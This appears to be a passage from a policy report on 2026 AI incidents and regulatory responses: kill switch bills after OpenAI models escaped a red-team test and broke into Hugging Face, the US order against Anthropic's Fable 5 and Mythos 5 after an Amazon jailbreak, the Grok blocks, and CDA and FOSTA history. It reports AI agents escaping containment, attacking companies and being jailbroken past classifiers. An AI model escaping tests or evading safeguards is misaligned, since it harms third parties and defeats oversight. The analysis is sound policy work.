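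The sponsors presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in and the June order, saying it addressed the problems both had caused (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the text fits the break-in poorly. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI's models broke out during a structured test. The bill also covers systems offered to outsiders, and the company had not yet released one of the models, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The government's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. They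 might win, but a bill written in response to the break-in would very likely have settled the point.

In September, Anthropic disclosed that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop biological weapons. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* that the disclosure and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared the company was losing control had added to calls for Washington to halt AI's rapid advance. There was little agreement on how to do it.

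Senators proposed several responses within a few days. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, also a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. It would also override, or *pre-empt*, state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc,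 2026) reports senators saying that none of these would advance. Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a kill switch that the companies themselves would build and hold, whereas Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown. Kennedy tried to speed his bill through, but the Senate blocked the attempt (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*).

Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But on 16 September, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the window for acting before the November elections as "essentially shut". In the last week of the Senate's session, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one about the cost of electricity, according to News From The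 States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). At the end of November there was still no federal law on the safety of the most capable models, and Lieu's bill remained in the House Homeland Security Committee.

### Why the bills stalled

Rivalry between committees cannot fully explain the delay in Congress's push to regulate AI, because there was also serious disagreement over policy. Drawing on New York Times reporting, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the delay to committees competing to lead and not to policy disagreement. The rivalry is real, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a new select committee on AI with the power to subpoena executives.

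That disagreement was about pre-emption and predated the summer's incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) appeared on 4 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Lieu would accept a floor and, according to Broadband Breakfast, would reject a ceiling. The House's FRONTIER Act began closer to a ceiling, but one sponsor has since outlined a version with a floor. If a law passed in response to an alarming event sets a ceiling, it can loosen the rules, much as Republican legislatures loosened gun laws after shootings. If Congress gave the government power to block dangerous models but cancelled stricter state duties to report incidents, companies could end up with fewer obligations in ordinary times than they had before the break-in. Whether the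 Senate draft would do this won't be clear until its text is public.

The president was another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Donald Trump's continuing opposition to regulation, although his administration was willing to restrict particular models. Politico cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, after the restrictions had made other governments wary of depending on it. Passing a law called the AI Kill Switch Act could have made that harder.

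Public support was broad but not strong. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. If few of them vote on the issue, a senator loses little by waiting. The elections may have changed this somewhat, since Democrats won the House and chose Lieu for their fourth-ranking post there. Lieu hoped to pass the bill in the session between the election and January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

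Officials who already had the power to act did not have to wait for new laws. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in, which OpenAI itself had called a "warning shot", was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had begun an investigation in the summer, and in October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is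 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

Kingdon's point about drafts applies even more strongly to powers that agencies already have. A ready draft still needs a majority in both chambers and a signature, while an agency with a suitable old law only has to decide to use it. But that law was written for something else, and consumer protection is an odd way to make companies contain their experiments.

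### A rogue model or a careless company

Klonick, a law professor, argues that the story people tell about the break-in determines the remedy they choose. OpenAI described models so capable that they fought their way out, and she thinks its apology worked as an advertisement. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products. She objects to kill switches because they suit a story about a rogue machine. A story about a careless company leads to the remedies she prefers, which are independent audits of its testing, security standards for dangerous experiments, and liability when outsiders get hurt. Several security specialists favoured that second story, including Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." Klonick also worries that a bad remedy would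 last, as cookie notices have, although they are widely thought to achieve little.

Part of this argument doesn't fit the dates. Lieu and Moran already had a draft of a kill switch bill more than a week before OpenAI told its story, so the story cannot have led them to that remedy, though it probably brought them more attention. Klonick's claim that most existing and proposed rules ignore what companies do inside their own laboratories is better supported. The bill's exception for structured testing is a good example.

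AI safety researchers have a strong reply to her, and she concedes much of it. They had warned for years that an autonomous agent might escape its test environment and attack a third party. Enthusiasts had dismissed the idea as speculation, but an agent then did so. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risks from AI, took the break-in as evidence that superintelligence is dangerous and renewed his call for an international ban on developing it.

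The two sides disagree mostly about whether a careful company would have been safe. Anthropic's and Meta's agents attacked companies after staff had mistakenly given them internet access, which supports Klonick. But OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which careful containment may not prevent. OpenAI had also deliberately lowered the models' guardrails to measure how well they could hack. Any laboratory that wants to know how dangerous its models are will have to do the same with increasingly capable ones. Better containment is therefore the more urgent remedy, and the case for it is stronger if the models are as capable as OpenAI said. An off switch is a reasonable backup, but it only helps after somebody notices a problem, and the models had taken tens of thousands of actions before anyone did.

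### Do warning shots move governments?

Evidence from mass shootings is discouraging for people who hope that an AI warning shot will persuade governments to act before a catastrophe. After shootings, legislators proposed more bills but changed their votes little, and the clearest change in the law was a loosening that many alarmed citizens opposed. The one sign of tightening came after shootings with ten or more deaths. If that pattern holds more widely, governments learn mainly from events with many victims, so a warning shot, which is valuable because it has few, may not move them. The AI evidence from 2026 looks similar so far, with many bills and no federal law.

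One reason for hope is that the *Exxon Valdez* ended a long deadlock even though it killed nobody when it ran aground in March 1989. The resulting law took about 17 months, until August 1990. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, with an election in between, so it is too soon to say that the break-in failed to prompt Congress to act. The finding that policy windows open as experience accumulates also favours patience, because several incidents occurred in quick succession in 2026. AI may prove more like oil spills than guns as long as the two parties have not taken opposite sides. But even an eventual law would be weak evidence that anyone had learned much from a warning shot. DeLeo and colleagues caution that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing programmes.

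Executive branches react to warning shots more readily than legislatures do. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of the world's most capable models without a vote in Congress, after a report that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. People who say that warning shots do nothing are mostly thinking of legislatures.

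## Two hurried AI restrictions in 2026 and why they were so broad

The Commerce Department issued its June order against Anthropic about a day after officials heard of the flaw. Ten days earlier, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach to the same danger. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also had to design a framework in which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of new models. This technically left officials free to use another law, as they did against Anthropic.

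### How a phone call became a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted partners for defending software. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

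Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a *jailbreak*, a technique that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every laboratory's leading models, but the government's order covered only one laboratory.

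At 5:21 p.m. on Friday Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before it could supply Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restrictions covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that other companies had built Claude models into their own sales platforms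 and coding tools, so a foreign employee might be using a model that Anthropic had supplied to an American firm.

The government already had concerns about Anthropic before the phone call. Anthropic had given it a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the proposal came before the event, as it had with the kill switch bill. The Trump administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

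### What the jailbreak proved

Officials never published their reasons for the order. Most of the public case for it came from posts by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and from unnamed officials talking to reporters. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two positions, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds detail.

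| Point in dispute | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak revealed | A few minor software flaws that people already knew about | "Operability of a cyber weapon", in Sacks's words (Rozenshtein) |
| How much warning it had | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details (Axios) | Hours of talks, in which chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Nolan) |
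| Whether other models were as dangerous | Others could do everything in Amazon's report | No other model on the market had reached Mythos's level (Axios) |
| Chinese access | The White House never raised it | Unnamed sources said officials suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak (Nolan) |

Anthropic tested its claim in the third row. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. It said every model it tried could also write the demonstration code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

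More than 125 security leaders, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions (Fortune, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security start-up, organised the letter. He told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that GPT-5.5 would do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, and would need no jailbreak because it had no such filter. The real difference with Mythos, he said, was that it could work through an enormous body of code for hours and then build a complete attack, and Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do that.

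The government has a better argument than the one its officials made in public. Fable 5 was Mythos with safeguards added, so a minor jailbreak could matter a great deal even if its first outputs were harmless. Anthropic replied that its classifiers also block many harmless requests, and that a minor jailbreak unlocks only some of those. Testers can check whether a minor jailbreak can be extended to harmful requests, and one group had begun to do so. On 9 June the head of red-teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute said that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. Two more days of work had sometimes produced several harmful steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful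 behaviour. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found one. The British result was a stronger reason for concern than Amazon's, but there is no public evidence that Lutnick relied on it.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests that officials could apply. They can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Anthropic's comparison is close to decisive on the first test but almost irrelevant to the second. The case for the second is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But applying that test consistently would have meant restricting GPT-5.5 as well, and officials said that other models posed no comparable threat. That was a claim about added risk, and Amazon's report did little to support it.

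### A narrow law stretched over everyone

American export controls usually work through published lists of goods and technologies, which officials draw up with public notice and comment. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a faster tool that privately tells one company it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this use "unprecedented".

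Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, covers exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but Lutnick applied the second provision to every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. Legion LegalTech, an affected customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

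It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law was insufficient. Rozenshtein still considers the government's authority plausible, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop controlled items, and a model's answers might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never specified any dangerous answers. It also considers the argument that rivals could copy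 a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. That possibility seems a weak basis for calling access an export, because the rules on giving technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempt compiled software, even though a determined expert can reverse-engineer it.

Members of Congress raised the same doubts. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked whether the department had followed the statute's requirements for interagency review and public notice, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, partly answered at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said there had been no interagency review because an "is informed" letter does not require one. He insisted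 the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his own bureau had analysed the risk, he said this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office.

### What the government got for lifting the order

The order lasted 18 days and ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed off limits, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

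In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

Anthropic said in its own announcement that it would let government testers examine its most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for joint research. Much of this extended work it had done with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the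 new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconveniences lawful users, and its benefit is harder to identify. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes instead to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's test. If that test is right, the classifier keeps almost nothing from an attacker who copies Amazon's examples. It is worth having mainly if the technique could have led to more harmful uses.

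Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can others find or obtain it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the scale's first question. With a shared scale, officials could have known this on 11 June, and the scale is probably the most useful thing to come out of the affair. But its first question tests for added risk, which would benefit the companies drafting the scale. A government that believed in acting before an ability spreads would want a different scale.

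By the standard set out earlier, the June order was too broad. It denied Fable 5 to people in allied countries and at home, although narrower measures were available. The clearest example is that it also cut off vetted partners using Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, even though the hole in Fable 5's safeguards was not new evidence about them. The government could have left those partners alone and limited Fable 5 to approved customers while Anthropic worked on the flaw. It took a similar approach to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request on 26 June, two weeks after the letter. Officials could also have found out quickly how common the ability was, since Anthropic had checked Amazon's examples against GPT-5.5 by the evening of the order. They had one good excuse for haste if they truly believed that a Chinese group was already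 using the jailbreak, because a few days' delay might then have done serious harm. But no official has produced evidence that a Chinese group was using it.

### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Five months earlier, two governments had blocked an entire chatbot over one of its functions. Unlike the scare over Fable 5, this case plainly involved misuse. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. They spread the images on X, Musk's social network.

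On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to suspend access to Grok. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) gives the legal basis as a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to ensure their systems do not contain or spread prohibited content. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the ministry initially found Grok had no effective safeguards against making pornography from photographs of Indonesian residents. The ministry demanded an explanation from X, but its order suspended only Grok.

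Malaysia followed on 11 January, after a more formal exchange. Its communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards and better control of content that might break Malaysian law, including the Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998. X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to Bernama, the national news agency, the regulator complained that these replies focused on user reports of bad images and ignored the risks in the tool's design. The regulator called the block a precaution and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place.

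Indonesia kept its block until 1 February. Late in January the minister, Meutya Hafid, was still waiting for proof that Grok would comply, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). X then sent her a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, stricter enforcement of its rules and a procedure for responding to incidents. ANTARA, Indonesia's news agency, reported that her ministry restored access on condition that X kept these promises. An official said the ministry would check them continuously and block Grok again if it found violations, ANTARA also reported.

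The first visible change to the product came on 8 January, before either block, when xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This made abuse less convenient but did not stop anyone willing to pay. By then regulators from Europe to Asia had condemned the images, and some had opened inquiries without blocking the service. Their pressure, along with Malaysia's first notice, may have been enough to produce the subscriber limit. The blocks probably helped secure the written promises that followed, although X faced so much criticism at once that nobody can tell how much each government contributed.

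An inquiry keeps a service available to its lawful users while officials gather evidence, but it leaves possible victims exposed in the meantime, which is a serious drawback when the victims are children. A national block protects people less than it seems to, because people abroad can still alter a photograph of an Indonesian. It also takes a general-purpose chatbot away from everyone who uses it to translate a letter or do homework. Even so, the Grok blocks are easier to defend than the June order, because real people had already been harmed and Malaysia had twice asked for a narrower fix and received what it considered an inadequate answer.

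### Where the breadth came from

Two cases that both ended in broad rules can't prove what makes rules broad, since anything they share might be a coincidence. But comparisons within each case favour some explanations over others.

Officials in all three countries used powers they already had. The American testing framework was not due until August, so Kessler's bureau turned to what he later called the "tools at our disposal". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* described export control as the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The use of existing powers explains why both restrictions came quickly, but it explains the breadth of only the chatbot block. A ministry that controls access to websites and apps can block an entire chatbot, but only the company can switch off a single feature. Lutnick's power was narrower on paper than the order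 he issued. He could have named China and Russia, the sort of countries the regulation is aimed at, but he applied the order to the whole world.

The choice of category better explains why the restrictions were so broad. "Foreign person" already had a legal definition and "Grok" is a name, so both were easy to write into an order. "People who would use Fable 5 in an attack" and "requests to sexualise a real person's photograph" are much closer to the harm but much harder to enforce. The American category still turned out to be impossible to apply. Hoefer sees the same temptation to take the easier option in the choice between his two tests, because it is much simpler to establish that a model can do something dangerous than to work out how much it adds to what is already available.

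Haste and secrecy explain less of the restrictions' breadth than one might expect. Malaysia's regulator took eight days from first notice to block, explained itself in public and told X what it wanted, yet it still blocked the whole chatbot. But haste made the American order worse. With two weeks' notice, Anthropic could have trained its new classifier before losing any customers, or begun work on a way to check nationality. Secrecy kept outsiders from testing the government's case and left the company guessing how to satisfy officials. Stamos contrasted this with aviation, where, when a regulator grounds an aircraft, the manufacturer knows why and what it must do before the aircraft can fly again.

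Another explanation is that officials expect blame for failing to prevent a disaster but little for making a rule that goes too far. This fits the Grok cases well. Experts quoted in VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* praised the Indonesian block as the right step, and few people will publicly defend a tool that was producing sexual images of children. In the American case, security experts, members of both parties and allied governments objected within days, and the French politician Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a "wake-up call" about depending on American technology. This criticism probably helped to end the order so soon, but it came too late to influence the decision on 12 June. At that point Lutnick had a warning from one of the country's largest companies and no organised group of Fable 5 users to worry about, since the model had been on sale for only three days.

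The weakest explanation for these broad restrictions is that governments lack the staff to judge a narrower fix. Leicht and Phillips-Robins are right that most American agencies know little about AI, but CAISI is an exception, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. CAISI was already testing leading companies' models before release. Commerce lacked a rule linking CAISI's findings to particular restrictions, and perhaps the patience to wait for those findings. Malaysia also did not need rare expertise to see that a button for reporting images does not stop a chatbot from making them.

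The most important factor in both cases may have been that officials thought the company had refused to provide a narrow remedy. Only Anthropic could retrain its classifier and only xAI could change how Grok edited photographs, so officials who couldn't write a narrow rule themselves used a broad one to make the company act. If this is right, some of the breadth was deliberate. Sacks more or less admitted this when he wrote, a day after the shutdown, that the ball was "in Anthropic's court". The method worked in that both companies made promises and got their products back, but the harm fell mainly on customers, who had no part in the argument and no way to end it.

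## Online platforms and what vague rules do once in force

The officials who restricted Grok and Fable 5 each dealt with one company. Legislatures that restrict online material usually put a duty on every company that carries it and leave each one to work out what the duty covers. These companies, called *intermediaries*, host or transmit what other people write, film and advertise. How they respond depends less on what legislators intended than on what a cautious company lawyer thinks a court might decide.

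### Why a service removes lawful posts

A company that keeps an unlawful post up may face a heavy fine, and its managers may face prison. If it removes a lawful post, it loses little revenue and perhaps annoys a customer, while most of the loss falls on the person who posted it and the people who would have read it.

Some invented figures show when this imbalance matters. Suppose that one post in a thousand in some category is unlawful, that each post earns the service $1, and that a moderator can check a post for 20 cents. If the law is clear, the check settles the question. If the law is vague, some doubt remains, and a court might disagree with the moderator about, say, one approved post in 10,000. The service's expected gain from keeping an approved post is then

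$1 − $0.20 − (1/10,000 × penalty).

| | Penalty of $1,000 | Penalty of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | 80 cents gained | 80 cents gained |
| Vague rule | 70 cents gained | $99.20 lost |

An online service can tolerate a vague rule or a heavy penalty alone, but when it faces both, removing a doubtful post is cheaper than risking the penalty. It also has no reason to pay a moderator to check the post, since it will remove the post whatever the moderator decides. If one doubtful post in 1,000 is unlawful, the service removes 999 lawful posts along with it. If a feature consists entirely of doubtful posts, the service will probably close it. The feature's users then look for a substitute, and those who were breaking the law have the strongest reason to choose one that the law does not reach.

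CompuServe, an early online service, cut off more than 200 discussion groups in December 1995, while prosecutors in Munich were investigating it over pornography. It had no way to block the groups in Germany alone, so about four million subscribers around the world lost access.

### The Communications Decency Act

American legislators had the same worry that year. Senator James Exon proposed a ban on indecent material that children could reach online, and the Senate approved it in June 1995 by 84 votes to 16. Later that month *Time* magazine published a cover story on "cyberporn". It relied on a study in the *Georgetown Law Journal* by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, who reported that 83.5% of the pictures in the newsgroups that stored images were pornographic. Senator Charles Grassley repeated the figure in the Senate. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt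 University soon pointed out that, by Rimm's own numbers, less than 0.5% of messages on the internet were in newsgroups containing such pictures.

The Senate had voted before *Time* published the flawed study that people often blame for the law. At most, the study added to the alarm while the two chambers agreed on a final text, which President Clinton signed in February 1996. The Act took a year from proposal to signature, which is not especially fast, so haste does not explain its vagueness.

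The Act made it a crime to send "indecent" material knowingly to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it, with up to two years in prison. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that protecting children was a legitimate and important goal. But it objected that speakers could not tell what the two undefined terms meant or how they related to each other, and that a criminal penalty would make cautious people keep quiet. Because a web page is available everywhere, the Court also worried that its author would have to meet the standards of the most easily offended community in the country. A parent who emailed birth control advice to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison if people in the college town found it indecent.

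The Act offered a defence to sites that checked visitors' ages, for example by credit card. Commercial pornographers could afford these checks, and many already ran them. A charity with a page about safe sex could not afford them, so the Act would have been hardest on the speakers legislators were least concerned about.

The provisions were barely in force, so nobody learned how websites would have behaved under them. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of fifty groups shortly after the signing, according to Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, and within a week a judge had temporarily blocked part of the Act. *Internet Law 2005* (2005), a course text, notes that Congress had provided for an unusually fast review, by a three-judge panel and then directly by the Supreme Court. All nine justices found at least part of the provisions unconstitutional.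 Two of them, Sandra Day O'Connor and William Rehnquist, would have kept the ban for adults who knowingly sent indecent material to someone they knew to be a minor, which would have left most websites with little to fear.

The Act's defenders had a reasonable case. Though obscenity and child pornography were already illegal, no federal law dealt with online material that was lawful for adults and unsuitable for children. The government also argued that fear of such material kept families off the internet, but the Court rejected this because the internet was growing so quickly. By the standard set out earlier in this report, the strongest objection to the Act was that the Court could point to a narrower measure, software that let parents filter what their children saw. The Court expected such software to become widely available.

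The part of the Act that survived, *section 230*, did the opposite of what Exon wanted. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post because the company moderated its message boards, which gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden responded with section 230, under which a service is generally not liable as the publisher of what its users post, and can remove material in good faith without becoming liable. In the invented example above, section 230 removes the penalty, so the service can keep lawful posts and remove the ones it dislikes. A federal appeals court gave the same reasoning in a 1997 case against America Online, saying that if a service became liable as soon as somebody complained about a post, it would remove whatever people complained about.

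### Backpage and FOSTA

Section 230 also protected companies that profited from terrible things. The classified advertising site Craigslist dominated the online market for paid sex until September 2010, when it removed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers moved to a rival, Backpage. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that section 230 barred a suit by three young women who said traffickers had sold them through Backpage when they were minors. A Senate inquiry then reported that Backpage had been deleting words that suggested a girl was under age before publishing the advertisements.

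Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which passed the House 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, and became law on 11 April 2018. It was hardly a panic measure, since it took about a year and addressed a problem that attorneys general had been complaining about since 2010.

FOSTA made it a crime to run an online platform with the intent to "promote or facilitate" another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the offence involves the prostitution of at least five people, or if the operator recklessly disregards that it is contributing to sex trafficking. FOSTA also removed section 230's protection against some state prosecutions and some suits by trafficking victims. A platform's lawyers had to decide whether a forum where sex workers warned each other about violent clients might "facilitate" prostitution.

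Moderators also had little chance of recognising trafficking in advertisements. Federal prosecutors told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, that advertisements rarely if ever show that a seller is being forced or is a child, although some use coded terms such as "fresh" or "new in town". A platform therefore could not separate consensual adult advertisements from the others by reading them.

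Many services closed whole sections or shut down. Two days after the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, including ordinary lonely-hearts ads, explaining that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit, a discussion site, shut several forums about escorts. Some smaller advertising sites closed or blocked American visitors. Pounced, a dating site for people who enjoy dressing as cartoon animals, also closed because its operators could not take on the legal risk.

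GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) cautions that nobody can separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the government's seizure of Backpage on 6 April, five days before the law took effect. This is right about the market as a whole. But the closures at Craigslist and Reddit came in March, before the seizure, so it can't have prompted them. They are the clearest evidence that the law drove services to remove lawful material, even before it was in force.

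The two events pushed many platforms to move their servers and domain names abroad, mostly to Europe. No single site replaced Backpage, and sellers made more use of social media and of "sugar dating" sites, which arrange relationships for money. GAO reported that investigators found it harder to gather tips and evidence as a result. Above the Law's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230* (2021) reprinted a speech in which a senator opposing the bill had warned that it would send offenders to the dark web, the part of the internet that needs special software. He was right that they would move beyond easy reach, but prosecutors told GAO that most advertisements stay on the ordinary web, because buyers have to be able to find them.

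Prosecutors hardly used the new FOSTA offence. They brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who ran such platforms between 2014 and 2020, and only one, in June 2020, involved a FOSTA charge. Reason counts six cases after the law passed, five of them without FOSTA charges. Officials said this was because the law was new and older statutes on racketeering and money laundering worked well. They had used those statutes to seize Backpage, which undermines the claim by Senator John McCain and other sponsors that existing law protected Backpage from liability. The New Republic calls McCain's claim untrue.

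McCain was half right, because section 230 had stopped victims from suing but had never prevented federal prosecution. The well-known finding that prosecutors used FOSTA once also covers only part of the law. Congress asked GAO to study the new criminal offence and the damages attached to it, which no victim had won by March 2021. It did not ask about suits under the older trafficking law, which FOSTA had partly freed from section 230. Victims have since brought such suits against large platforms, with limited success. In a 2022 case against Reddit, a federal appeals court held that victims must show that the platform's own conduct broke the trafficking law.

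#### What happened to sex workers

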